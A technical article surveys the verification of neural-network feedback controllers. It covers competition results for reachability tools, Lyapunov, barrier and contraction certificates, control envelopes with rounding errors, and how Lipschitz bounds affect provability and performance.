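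Verifying a closed loop also requires a copy of the network for each control step. The car-following controller has 100 neurons and the guarantee covers 50 steps, so the full calculation contains 5,000 neurons. For the simple car model, 500 neurons over 50 steps make 25,000. The tool must also bound the sines and products in the plant's equations between copies.

### More control steps

A simple formula shows how error compounds. Let rₖ be the radius of the enclosure after k steps, and suppose that each cycle multiplies the radius by a and adds a fixed error e:

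rₖ₊₁ = a·rₖ + e.

After k steps the radius is

rₖ = aᵏr₀ + e(aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1).

If a is 1.05, the first term grows elevenfold in 50 steps and about 39 billionfold in 500. If a is 0.95, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second never exceeds 20e, however long the horizon. The factor a depends on the tool's bounds as well as the system. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, the true set halves at each step, but intervals give a = 1.5. A long horizon is therefore feasible if the tool's bounds shrink along with the true set.

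The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because the error of each cycle depends on the width of the set. A straight line fits a smooth curve well over a short range, and the error grows roughly with the square of the range. This gives

rₖ₊₁ = a·rₖ + b·rₖ².

With a = 0.9 and b = 1, the radius shrinks if it starts below 0.1 and grows if it starts above. From 0.09, it falls to 0.03 after thirty steps. From 0.11, it rises slowly to 0.13 after ten steps and 0.23 after twenty, then passes 1,000 by the thirtieth. CORA fails in this way on the spacecraft-docking problem, where simulated trajectories look stable but the computed set explodes. The threshold also helps explain why a tool that fails on one starting set can succeed on a slightly smaller one.

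The cart-and-pole problem has the longest horizon in the competition. Its controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 control steps, ten times as many as in the car-following problem. It also requires unusual precision. The cart's position and the pole's angle can each start up to 0.1 from zero and must be within 0.001 after 400 steps, so the enclosure has to become a hundred times narrower. CORA proved this in 227 seconds after shrinking the starting set, and no other tool produced a proof. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the rapid control steps make the bounds too loose.

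Discrete choices also multiply as the horizon lengthens. In the competition's vertical collision-avoidance problem, networks issue a climb or descent advisory every second for ten seconds. The pilot can respond to many of the advisories with any of three accelerations, which allows up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of responses. The full requirement covers all of them, but the organisers let tools assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

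Because of this simplification, a proof for the middle choice doesn't cover a pilot who responds differently. For one of the four starting climb rates, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system under the middle choice but found a violation under the worst one.

A statistical method can avoid accumulating errors. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes GoTube, a tool that took part that year. It builds its enclosure by solving optimisation problems over trajectories from the whole starting set, instead of enclosing one approximate set inside another at every step. Its developers say it can handle wider starting sets and much longer horizons, and give the cart and pole as an example. However, the enclosure is correct only up to a chosen level of confidence, so GoTube can't replace a sound verifier when an operator needs certainty. Higher confidence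 also takes more time.

### More state variables

When bounds are too loose, the usual remedy is to cut the starting set into smaller boxes. Suppose the tool cuts the range of each of n state variables into k parts. Every part of the first range combines with every part of the second, and so on, which gives

k × k × … × k = kⁿ

boxes. Cutting each range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables, 10,000 for four and a trillion for twelve.

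The quadrotor problem is an example of this growth. The drone's three positions and three velocities, six of its twelve state variables, can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The drone must rise to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, with a horizon of 50 control steps. CROWN-Reach split each position range into eight parts and one velocity range into two, giving 1,024 boxes, and took 3,466 seconds to verify them in parallel. Splitting all six ranges into eight parts would have given 262,144 boxes and taken about ten days at the same rate.

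JuliaReach's proof took ten seconds and covers a box spanning only a hundredth of each of the six starting ranges. Covering the full starting set would require 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes of this size. At ten seconds each, they would take more than 300,000 years on the same machine, and the proof might still fail for some of them.

CORA took 33 seconds for the full set because its polynomial zonotopes stay tight over a wider region. Computer speed matters much less than this tightness, since a machine a hundred times faster would still take thousands of years to process JuliaReach's trillion boxes.

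The choice of cuts matters as well as their number. In the double-pendulum problem, which has four state variables, JuliaReach took 825 seconds with 72 boxes, while CROWN-Reach took 67 seconds with 225. CORA returned "unknown".

Finding a violation does not require any of this work if a likely starting point is easy to guess. The airplane has twelve state variables and six commands, but CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took less than seven seconds to show that its controller breaks the requirement. JuliaReach started with every variable at its highest allowed value and found a violation within seven control steps.

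### The 2026 competition results

The four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or requirements. The table gives the outcomes for seven of the problems and leaves out immrax because its commands are continuously updated.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
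| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

Two proofs of the same problem can cover different behaviour. For example, the simple car model includes a small disturbance to its speed, which JuliaReach treats as unknown but constant throughout the run.

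The size of a system is a poor guide to whether a tool will verify it. The spacecraft has a third of the quadrotor's state variables and a shorter horizon, and its equations of motion are linear, but no tool has verified it. Sasaki and colleagues blame the requirement, which limits the speed by a nonlinear formula:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Another reason may be that the spacecraft can start very close to its speed limit. At the closest starting point, where both position coordinates are 70, the distance is 99 and the limit is 0.403. The fastest starting speed is 0.396, which leaves a margin of under 2 per cent before the spacecraft has moved, so even a slight over-approximation will cross the limit. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting velocities, which cuts the fastest speed to 0.198, well below the limit.

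A designer could instead keep the full starting set and build the controller to stay further from the limit, but the system would then move more slowly or cautiously.

Progress from 2025 to 2026 was mostly in speed. The benchmarks and hardware were the same, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts of the four returning tools were essentially unchanged. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 and on the simple car model from 16 seconds to 7, after its developers rewrote the Taylor-model code. One year is a short period, but the result is consistent with how splitting scales. With six wide variables, a tool that runs three times as fast can cut each range into only 1.2 times as many parts in the same time.

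### Results in discrete time

CLIPPER, the tool that splits both the plant and the network, did not take part in the 2026 round. Akinwande and colleagues tested it and five other tools on 12 instances from the 2025 problem set, after replacing each plant's continuous motion with a forward Euler formula.

Replacing continuous time with discrete time changes whether some requirements hold. In sampled trajectories, four of the 12 requirements appear to fail in discrete time, but competition tools proved that three of those four hold in continuous time. The discrete-time scores therefore can't be combined with the competition's.

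CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances by the paper's count, but "solved" has two meanings. For the eight requirements that hold, it means a proof. For the four that fail, it means that the tool managed to compute a reachable set. Separating the two gives a more modest picture:

| Tool | Instances solved, of 12 | Requirements proved, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 |
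| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 |

CLIPPER proved only one more problem than CORA, the attitude controller. CORA was faster on three of the five problems that both tools proved. On the simple car model, for example, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79.

The advantage over mixed-integer methods is much larger. On the simple car model, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERTVerify, an older tool of the same kind, took 16,348. Neither could handle the airplane, whose controller has only 220 neurons, because the encoding for twelve state variables and six commands was too large. CLIPPER computed the airplane's reachable set in 15 seconds. Most of the other gaps in these two tools' results are there because the tools only support ReLU controllers.

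Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures on the airplane and the attitude controller to polynomial zonotopes, which require more computation as the state dimension and network size grow. This can't be the whole explanation, since in continuous time CORA verified the attitude controller in five seconds and the twelve-variable quadrotor in 33. The Euler formulas or the settings for the discrete-time runs may have made these problems harder for it. CROWN-Reach, whose code Akinwande and colleagues had to modify, also failed on the car-following problem, which it had verified in three seconds in the competition. In discrete time, no tool proved the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft safe.

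## Can a certificate remove the time horizon?

A reachability tool has to follow the closed loop for as long as the guarantee lasts, so it can prove something about five seconds of driving but not about driving indefinitely. A certificate gives a guarantee with no time limit from a check that covers a single control step. The check has to show that from every state in some region, the system is still in that region one step later. The same argument then applies to every later step.

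### Lyapunov functions

The best-known certificate is the Lyapunov function, which gives each state x a number V(x) that behaves like energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, the state where the system should settle, and it falls at every step until the system gets there. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues write the conditions for a closed loop xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ) with equilibrium x* as

V(x*) = 0,

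V(x) > 0 for every other x,

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast V must fall.

The two-neuron controller in the earlier worked example turned its plant into xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ. With V(x) = x², we get V(xₜ₊₁) = 0.25xₜ² = 0.25V(xₜ), so the last condition holds with κ = 0.75. Applying this equality t times gives V(xₜ) = 0.25ᵗV(x₀), which shrinks to zero from any starting state, although the check involved only one step.

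For most nonlinear systems V falls only in part of the state space, and a trajectory might leave that part. The proof therefore uses a *sublevel set*, which contains all the states in a box B with V(x) below some threshold ρ. For every x in B, the tool must show that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

The guarantee covers only states where V is below ρ. From any such state, the next state is in B and its V is no higher, so it is also in the sublevel set. The sublevel set is therefore *forward invariant*, meaning that trajectories cannot leave it. Inside it V keeps shrinking, so the system converges. This makes the sublevel set a certified part of the *region of attraction*, the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium.

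In continuous time, the rate of change of V replaces the difference between steps, and the condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x). The tool must also check that the motion never points outwards where the sublevel set touches the edge of the box.

Errors matter much less when checking a certificate than in reachability analysis, where they compound. The tool divides the region into cells and bounds the condition on each one separately, so a loose bound affects only its own cell, and dividing that cell further usually tightens it.

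### The gap at the equilibrium

Cutting the region into smaller cells does not help at the equilibrium, where V and its decrease are both zero. Suppose a tool uses interval arithmetic to check the example on a cell from a to b, with a above zero. The next V is at most 0.25b² and the current V is at least a², so the tool can prove a decrease if b is less than 2a. Seven such cells on each side of zero cover the range from 1 to below 0.01, but no finite number reaches zero, and a cell that contains zero fails however small it is.

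One remedy is to accept a small tolerance ε:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ε.

Repeating this step bounds V by ε/κ in the long run. The tutorial's sample code uses κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.000001, so V ends up at no more than about 0.00001. If V were x², the state would end up within about 0.003 of the equilibrium.

Another remedy is to leave out a small sublevel set around the equilibrium and prove that every trajectory enters it and stays there. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does this, leaving out a set that fills less than 0.1 per cent of the region of attraction. Under either remedy, the theorem guarantees that the system ends up very close to the equilibrium, which is enough for most engineering purposes.

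The inequality with ε also covers disturbances. If a gust can add at most ε to V in one step, the system can't leave the sublevel set as long as ε ≤ κρ. For the loop xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + w, with w anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the values κ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02 work. The smallest threshold that satisfies ε ≤ κρ is then ρ = 0.04, so a state that starts between −0.2 and 0.2 stays there forever.

### Barrier functions and contraction metrics

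Many systems never need to settle. A delivery robot can drive around all day as long as it hits nothing. A *barrier function* h is at least zero on a safe set and negative outside it, and for some α above zero it satisfies

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the system never leaves the safe set. In the one-variable example, h(x) = 1 − x² is at least zero exactly when x is between −1 and 1. One step later it equals 1 − 0.25x², which is never smaller, so the state stays in that range. A *control* barrier function requires only that some permitted action satisfies the condition, so software can use it to correct unsafe commands at run time.

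A *contraction metric* proves that any two trajectories approach each other. It is a matrix M(x) that defines distance near each state. With J(x) for the derivatives of the closed loop and Ṁ(x) for the rate at which M changes along the motion, the condition is

M(x)J(x) + J(x)ᵀM(x) + Ṁ(x) ≼ −2cM(x),

where ≼ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The distance between two trajectories then shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ. In the example, the gap between any two trajectories halves at each step.

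Contraction suits a drone that has to follow many different flight paths, whereas a Lyapunov function covers only one destination. Under contraction, the drone's actual trajectory converges to the planned one. But the tool checks the contraction condition only within a certain region, so a guarantee with no time limit also needs a proof that trajectories stay inside that region.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

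Engineers rarely know a suitable V for a neural controller in advance, so they train one alongside it. V may be a second network or a quadratic formula with adjustable coefficients. The usual method is *counterexample-guided synthesis*:

1. Propose a controller and a certificate.
2. Search the region for a state that breaks the certificate's conditions.
3. Add that state to the training data, retrain both, and search again.
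4. When the search finds nothing, run a sound verifier over the whole region.

Chang, Roohi and Gao used this method in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver to find the counterexamples. An SMT solver takes a logical formula and looks for values that make it true. If the formula describes a violation, any solution is a new training example, and verification is complete when the solver proves that no solution exists. The solver dReal can handle the sines and products in plant equations, but it is slow.

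In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues made the search require much less computation by following gradients to look for counterexamples and using α,β-CROWN only for the final proof. MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024) describes their main demonstration, a simulated drone that hovers using only lidar readings. It also quotes Gao, from the 2019 team, who calls scalability "the key bottleneck".

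The time needed to check a certificate depends heavily on the verifier. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables, dReal took almost 11 hours to check a certificate from the two-stage method of Li and colleagues, while α,β-CROWN took four seconds. On the other two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN was roughly 30 to 430 times faster. For a cart and pole, dReal returned no answer.

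Some conditions need no search because the designer can build them in. With the equilibrium at zero, the formula V(x) = xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x is positive everywhere else for any matrix R. A controller can also subtract its own output at the equilibrium and add the correct command, so that it always holds the system there. The two-stage paper reports that, for a vehicle following a curved path, the published code for the 2019 method forces the steering command to zero at the equilibrium, where the vehicle has to keep turning. The vehicle therefore could not stay at the supposed equilibrium, and the stability guarantee for that system was void.

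Training can also satisfy the conditions by making V so large that almost no state has a value below the threshold ρ. The controller that is easiest to verify could then be one whose guarantee covers almost no states. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) discourages this by adding a penalty whenever too few sampled states lie inside the sublevel set.

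### The certified region as a measure of capability

An operator who needs the guarantee has to keep the system inside the certified region, so the size of that region limits what the controller can do. Shi and colleagues trained their controllers directly against the verifier's bounds and compared them with Yang and colleagues' controllers. The percentages below are the certified volume as a share of the volume of the box each method searched.

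| System | State variables | Controller network | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 layers, 8 neurons wide | 42%, 33 s | 88%, 2 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 2 layers, 8 neurons wide | – | 8%, 3 s |
| Planar take-off and landing | 6 | 2 layers, 8 neurons wide | – | 0.9%, 16 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2 layers, 8 neurons wide | 0.06%, 1.1 hours | 1%, 49 s |
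| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 2 layers, 8 neurons wide | 0.0007%, 8.9 hours | 0.1%, 0.8 hours |

The lidar drone has four physical variables, which a second small network estimates, and four more for the errors in those estimates.

Part of the fall from 88 to 0.1 per cent is geometric, because a shape half as wide as its box in each of eight directions fills only 1/256 of it. The region certified for the lidar drone has the same volume as a box 43 per cent as wide as the search box. The improvement over Yang and colleagues on this system is 164-fold by volume but less than twofold in each direction. Some states in the box may also be impossible to recover from with the available motors, in which case no controller could reach 100 per cent.

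The search box can restrict capability. The cart-and-pole box has a volume of 16, so no region certified inside it can be larger. The two-stage method enlarges the box during training to include the states that successful trajectories pass through, and it certified a region with a volume of about 306. Verification took 21 hours, compared with three seconds for the controller in the table. The gap is partly due to the plant model, since the 21-hour proof covers continuous motion while the three-second one covers only a discrete-time formula.

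A controller can work from states outside its certified region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to verify a controller for a magnetically levitated iron ball, a system with three state variables. Numerical checks suggest that the controller stabilises the ball from a wider range of states than the proof covers.

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the learned method certified larger invariant regions than a standard linear controller on rings of interacting units, so certification doesn't always mean settling for less than a classical design. The same paper calls verification in high dimensions an open challenge for all neural Lyapunov methods.

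### Why more state variables are still a problem

Even without a time horizon, the verifier must cover a whole region of states, and the number of cells this takes grows quickly with the state dimension. Shi and colleagues divided their regions into as many as 29 million cells during training and proved at least 94 per cent of them. To finish the proofs, the verifier then examined 12 cells for the pendulum with a strong motor, about 18,000 for the cart and pole, 154 million for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the lidar drone.

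These proofs also depend on very simple designs. The controllers for the systems with four or more variables have fewer layers than the pendulum's, and their certificates are quadratic formulas instead of networks. The sublevel sets of a quadratic formula are ellipsoids, so the certified region can't match an irregular region of attraction. A neural certificate can, but it takes longer to check. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) describes the same trade-off for barrier functions, where a larger network can certify a larger safe set but takes more computation to verify. Its linear-bound method verified larger networks than SMT solvers could. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reports larger certified regions from networks structured to be positive by construction,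 but leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

Simplifying the plant is another option. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. This removes the sines and cosines, but a proof then covers the approximation, not the original equations.

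A controller can work well and still have no certificate that the tool can check. When Li and colleagues left out the counterexample stage of their two-stage method, every sampled trajectory of the cart and pole still converged. But a gradient search found violations of the Lyapunov conditions in every run, so none of the runs could produce a proof. Such a violation rules out the candidate Lyapunov function V as a certificate, but the controller may still work, because V can rise briefly along a trajectory that converges.

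The full method ran into the same difficulty on larger systems. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove that trajectories never leave one sublevel set, which required checking only a thin shell at the set's edge. It did not prove that the drone settles. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, more than a million sampled trajectories converged, but the gradient search often still found violations, so there was no proof of either property.

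### Contraction in ten dimensions

Work on contraction metrics has handled systems with more state variables, but its guarantee is weaker. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) bounds every entry of the matrix in the contraction condition on each cell of a partition. For each cell, it then builds one matrix from the largest possible value of each diagonal entry and the largest possible absolute value of each off-diagonal entry, and checks that this matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The method needs neither an SMT solver nor a general branch-and-bound search. If a cell fails the check, the method can halve it along every variable, giving 2ⁿ smaller cells for n variables.

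Davydov tested the method on a pendulum. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the metric had two layers of 32 neurons, and training started with 256 cells. The certified box covers angles up to 160 degrees on either side of the equilibrium and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second.

Davydov later showed, with Harapanahalli and Coogan, that ignoring signs can make the test reject matrices that should pass, and that the problem worsens in higher dimensions. Their example is an n × n matrix whose entries all equal −t, with t positive. It has no positive eigenvalue, so it should pass. But ignoring the signs raises its largest eigenvalue to t(n − 2), so it fails for any system with more than two variables. Their method, published in March 2026, keeps the signs and needs 2ⁿ eigenvalue checks per cell. That is 1,024 checks for a quadrotor with ten state variables, whereas checking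 every combination of extreme entries would take more than 10³⁰.

They also rearranged the contraction formula so that each term appears fewer times. In a one-variable example, interval bounds on the standard form ran from −5.75 to 1.5, which doesn't rule out a positive value. The rearranged form gave −5 to 0, which is enough for a proof. The two forms are mathematically equal, so the controller lost no capability.

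Training and certifying the quadrotor's controller took 644 seconds. The controller and the metric each have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The region is 20 metres wide in each direction and allows speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis and roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. The method divided only the ranges of roll and pitch, which gave 100 cells. Dividing all ten ranges as finely would have given ten billion cells. The method could use so few cells partly because the drone's acceleration depends only on its thrust, roll and pitch. A ten-variable system with more tightly coupled equations could be much harder.

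The proof does not show that the drone stays inside the region, so the guarantee holds indefinitely only for flights that stay inside. In simulation, some flights left the region, then came back and converged to the planned path. The proof also puts no limit on the commands the controller may give.

### Reusing a proof about the plant

VerSAILLE, mentioned earlier, needs no learned certificate. It relies on a *control envelope*, a range of actions that an engineer has already proved safe for the plant. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, explain it with a robot that drives towards a wall. The robot is at distance p and chooses a speed v, which it keeps for up to T seconds. It can stop but not reverse. The envelope allows any speed that satisfies

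v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0.

If p is at least zero now, it will be at least zero when the robot next chooses a speed, and therefore at every later choice. The condition p ≥ 0 serves the same purpose as a barrier function, but it comes from the engineer's understanding of the plant. In practice, the engineer writes the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions.

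For a network f that chooses the speed, it remains to show that

whenever p ≥ 0, f(p) ≥ 0 and p − T·f(p) ≥ 0.

This is an open-loop property, so an ordinary network verifier can check it. The loss in capability depends on how much the envelope permits. A network fails the check if it has learned a safe manoeuvre that the engineer did not allow for.

### Rounding errors over unlimited time

The robot's proof assumes exact arithmetic. At p = 0 the envelope allows only zero speed, so the slightest rounding error could push the robot into the wall. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because a robot that cannot reverse can never undo an error. If it stops a metre away but creeps forward at a millimetre per second, it hits the wall in under 17 minutes. A five-millimetre margin could cover this error in a five-second proof, but no fixed margin can cover it in a proof with no time limit.

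Teuber and colleagues therefore test the envelope before they test any network. They treat the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent then adds an error of up to δ. The envelope is robust if the controller always has a winning move. The robot's envelope is not robust, but it becomes so if the robot can reverse, since some speed then always satisfies p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0. The verifier treats the error as an extra input e and checks that

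whenever p ≥ 0 and −δ ≤ e ≤ δ, p − T(f(p) + e) ≥ 0.

The same problem appeared in a published case study. An envelope that earlier work on VerSAILLE had used for adaptive cruise control with continuous acceleration was not robust to errors in the network's output. Teuber and colleagues modified it and then proved safety for unlimited time under bounded errors. An envelope for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft tolerated limited errors without change.

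The last step is to keep the deployed program within the error bound. A tool called Daisy chooses how many bits to use for each number in the network's calculations. With ten bits after the binary point, for example, storing a number introduces an error of less than 0.001. Daisy adds up the effect of these errors and selects bit lengths that use few resources while keeping the final command within δ of the exact one. The guarantee then applies to the rounded arithmetic that the hardware performs.

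## What does it cost to make a controller smooth?

Reachability bounds and certificates both tend to be tighter when a small change in the state produces only a small change in the command. Engineers call such a controller smooth, but they use the word for three different properties:

- *Continuity* means that the command never jumps. Every network with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations is continuous. A controller that issues the highest-scoring of several advisories is not, because its choice flips when two scores cross.
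- *Differentiability* means that the graph has no corners. Sigmoid and tanh networks are differentiable, but ReLU networks generally are not.
- *A small Lipschitz constant* means that the command never changes steeply.

A controller can have one of these properties without the others. The function tanh(1000x) is differentiable everywhere but climbs from nearly −1 to nearly 1 as x goes from −0.003 to 0.003. ReLU(0.1x) has a corner, but its slope never exceeds 0.1.

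### How a Lipschitz bound limits the reachable set

Suppose that over one control step the next state changes by at most A per unit change in the current state, and by at most B per unit change in the command. If the controller's Lipschitz constant is at most L, two states a distance r apart produce commands at most Lr apart. The next states are then at most

(A + BL)r

apart, so the radius of the reachable set grows by a factor of at most A + BL per step. With A = 1 and B = 0.1, lowering L from 10 to 1 cuts this factor from 2 to 1.1. Over fifty steps, the limit on total growth falls from about 10¹⁵ to 117.

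The factor can never be less than A, because the formula doesn't account for the direction of the command. In the earlier two-neuron example, the plant is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.5c and L is 1. The formula gives a factor of 1.5, the same as interval arithmetic, although the true set halves at every step. A proof of stability therefore needs a method that also tracks the sign of the controller's slope. A small L can help such a method too, because it keeps later input sets narrower, and relaxations are tighter over narrow sets.

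### Building the bound into the network

The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. The usual activations never stretch their inputs, so the product of the layers' largest singular values is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. *Spectral normalisation* divides each matrix by its largest singular value, which makes this product 1, and the designer can then scale the network to any chosen L. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies this method to walking robots. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier humanoid work constrained the slope mainly to stop the robots' movements from oscillating, rather than to help with proofs.

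The product of the layers' largest singular values can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Two neurons can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose slope never exceeds 1. Each of the two weight matrices has a largest singular value of √2, so the product is 2, and spectral normalisation shrinks the output to |x|/2. It also reduces the two-neuron controller c = −x to c = −x/2, so the closed loop shrinks the state by a quarter per step instead of a half.

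*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares spectral normalisation with three alternatives. "Almost orthogonal" (AOL) layers rescale the weights so that training tends to bring all the singular values close to 1, and Cayley layers make them exactly 1. Sandwich layers jointly bound the weights before and after an activation, so the individual matrices can have larger singular values. For example, a Sandwich layer with two neurons can compute |x| without scaling it down and still guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1.

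Controllers with memory need a different construction. A recurrent equilibrium network guarantees both a Lipschitz bound and contraction, meaning that the effect of its initial memory fades. But its neurons feed one another within a single time step, so the computer has to solve an equation at every step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) avoids this by connecting a linear system in a loop with an ordinary 1-Lipschitz network. The new design trained and ran up to ten times faster, with similar performance. Both guarantees cover only the network, so the closed loop still needs its own proof.

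### The least slope that can stabilise a system

An unstable plant needs a controller that responds strongly enough to counteract it. Consider the plant

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + u(xₜ),

with u(0) = 0, so that the system can rest at zero. If the controller's Lipschitz constant is L, the command at x is at most L|x| in size, and so

|xₜ₊₁| ≥ |a|·|xₜ| − L|xₜ| = (|a| − L)|xₜ|.

If L is below |a| − 1, the factor |a| − L is greater than 1 and the state moves away from zero at every step. With a = 3 and L = 1.5, each step multiplies the distance from zero by at least 1.5, so a state that starts at 0.001 is more than 3 away from zero after twenty steps. More training or more neurons cannot prevent this, because the inequality holds for every function with that Lipschitz constant.

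The inequality also limits how fast a stable system can settle. Halving the distance to zero at every step requires L to be at least 2.5, and reaching zero in one step requires at least 3. The growth limit A + BL is lower for a smaller L. It is 4.5 for L = 1.5 and 6 for L = 3. A designer who compared these two values by the growth limit alone would choose L = 1.5, which is too small to stabilise the plant.

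The bound L does not reduce performance once it is large enough to allow the best controller. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) describes controllers that learned to imitate an optimal linear controller. As the bound rose to 0.51, their shortfall in normal operation shrank, while their shortfall under perturbation grew. Raising the bound further had no effect, because the learned controller already matched the optimal one.

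For some plants no finite L is enough. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the continuous-time example

x′ = x + u³.

The command u = −∛(2x) turns the system x′ = x + u³ into x′ = −x, which settles at zero from any starting state, but the command's slope at zero is infinite. If the command's size is at most L|x|, then the size of u³ is at most L³|x|³, which is too small to overcome x when |x| is below 1/L¹·⁵, so the state drifts away from zero. Every ReLU, sigmoid or tanh network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so none of them can make this system settle exactly at zero. They can hold it nearby, since u = −10x brings the state to about 0.03 from zero and u = −100x brings it to 0.001.

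### What the bound does to return

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) first tested Lipschitz-bounded controllers on a motor that must swing a pendulum upright. A bound of 4 lowered the average reward only slightly, from −153 with no bound to −157, where zero would be perfect, even though the optimal controller for this task switches abruptly between opposite torques. A tighter bound of 3 hurt performance. The bound of 4 also made the controller more robust. In the trials shown, the bounded controller kept the pendulum upright despite a delay of 0.1 seconds or a small deliberate error in the measured state, while the unbounded controller did not.

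They then trained networks to play the video game Pong from its images. The score is the difference in goals and runs from −21 to 21. Networks without a bound averaged 20.1.

| Lipschitz bound | Spectral normalisation | AOL | Cayley | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | −18.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| 10 | −19.4 | −16.9 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| 20 | −18.7 | −9.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
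| 100 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 |

At a bound of 20, spectral normalisation lowered the score by almost 39 points and Sandwich layers did not lower it, so most of the loss came from the way the designers enforced the bound. Sandwich networks with a bound of 5 still won easily, though the steepest slope found in them was about 4, compared with about 6 in the spectral networks with a bound of 20, so excessive smoothness alone does not explain the loss. Barbara and colleagues think that spectral normalisation restricts training to a small set of networks that contains no good players. To make a Sandwich network with a bound of 10 lose, an attacker had to make changes to the images that were more than ten times as large as for a network with no bound when measured over the whole image, and about five times as large when measured by the biggest change to any one pixel.

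Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, found similarly small losses in performance on four simulated control tasks. They trained networks to imitate expert controllers, with a penalty on Lipschitz constants above a target. "Worst case" means the lowest average return under several kinds of bounded error in the measured state.

| Task | Target bound | Normal return, without and with bound | Worst-case return, without and with bound |
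|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 → 3,330 | 889 → 1,094 |
| Walker | 30 | 4,378 → 4,370 | 1,394 → 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 → 5,313 | 2,348 → 3,548 |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 483 → 473 | 186 → 207 |

The loss in normal return is at most about 2 per cent, well within the variation between runs. However, the table shows a well-chosen bound for each task, and Wu and colleagues report that setting the bound too small lowered normal return.

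They also prove a limit on how much return an error in the measured state can cost, but for these controllers the limit is too loose to be useful. For a controller that chooses its actions at random, with probabilities set by the network, the loss is at most

R·L·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward per step, L is the Lipschitz constant of the action probabilities and ε is the size of the error. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The cart and pole earns 1 per step, and the paper's formula converts the network's bound of 10 into L = 20. With ε = 0.1 and a typical γ of 0.99, the guarantee is that the controller loses no more than 20,000. The largest possible discounted return is 100, so this rules nothing out. The network's bound would have to be below 0.05 before the guarantee ruled out a total loss.

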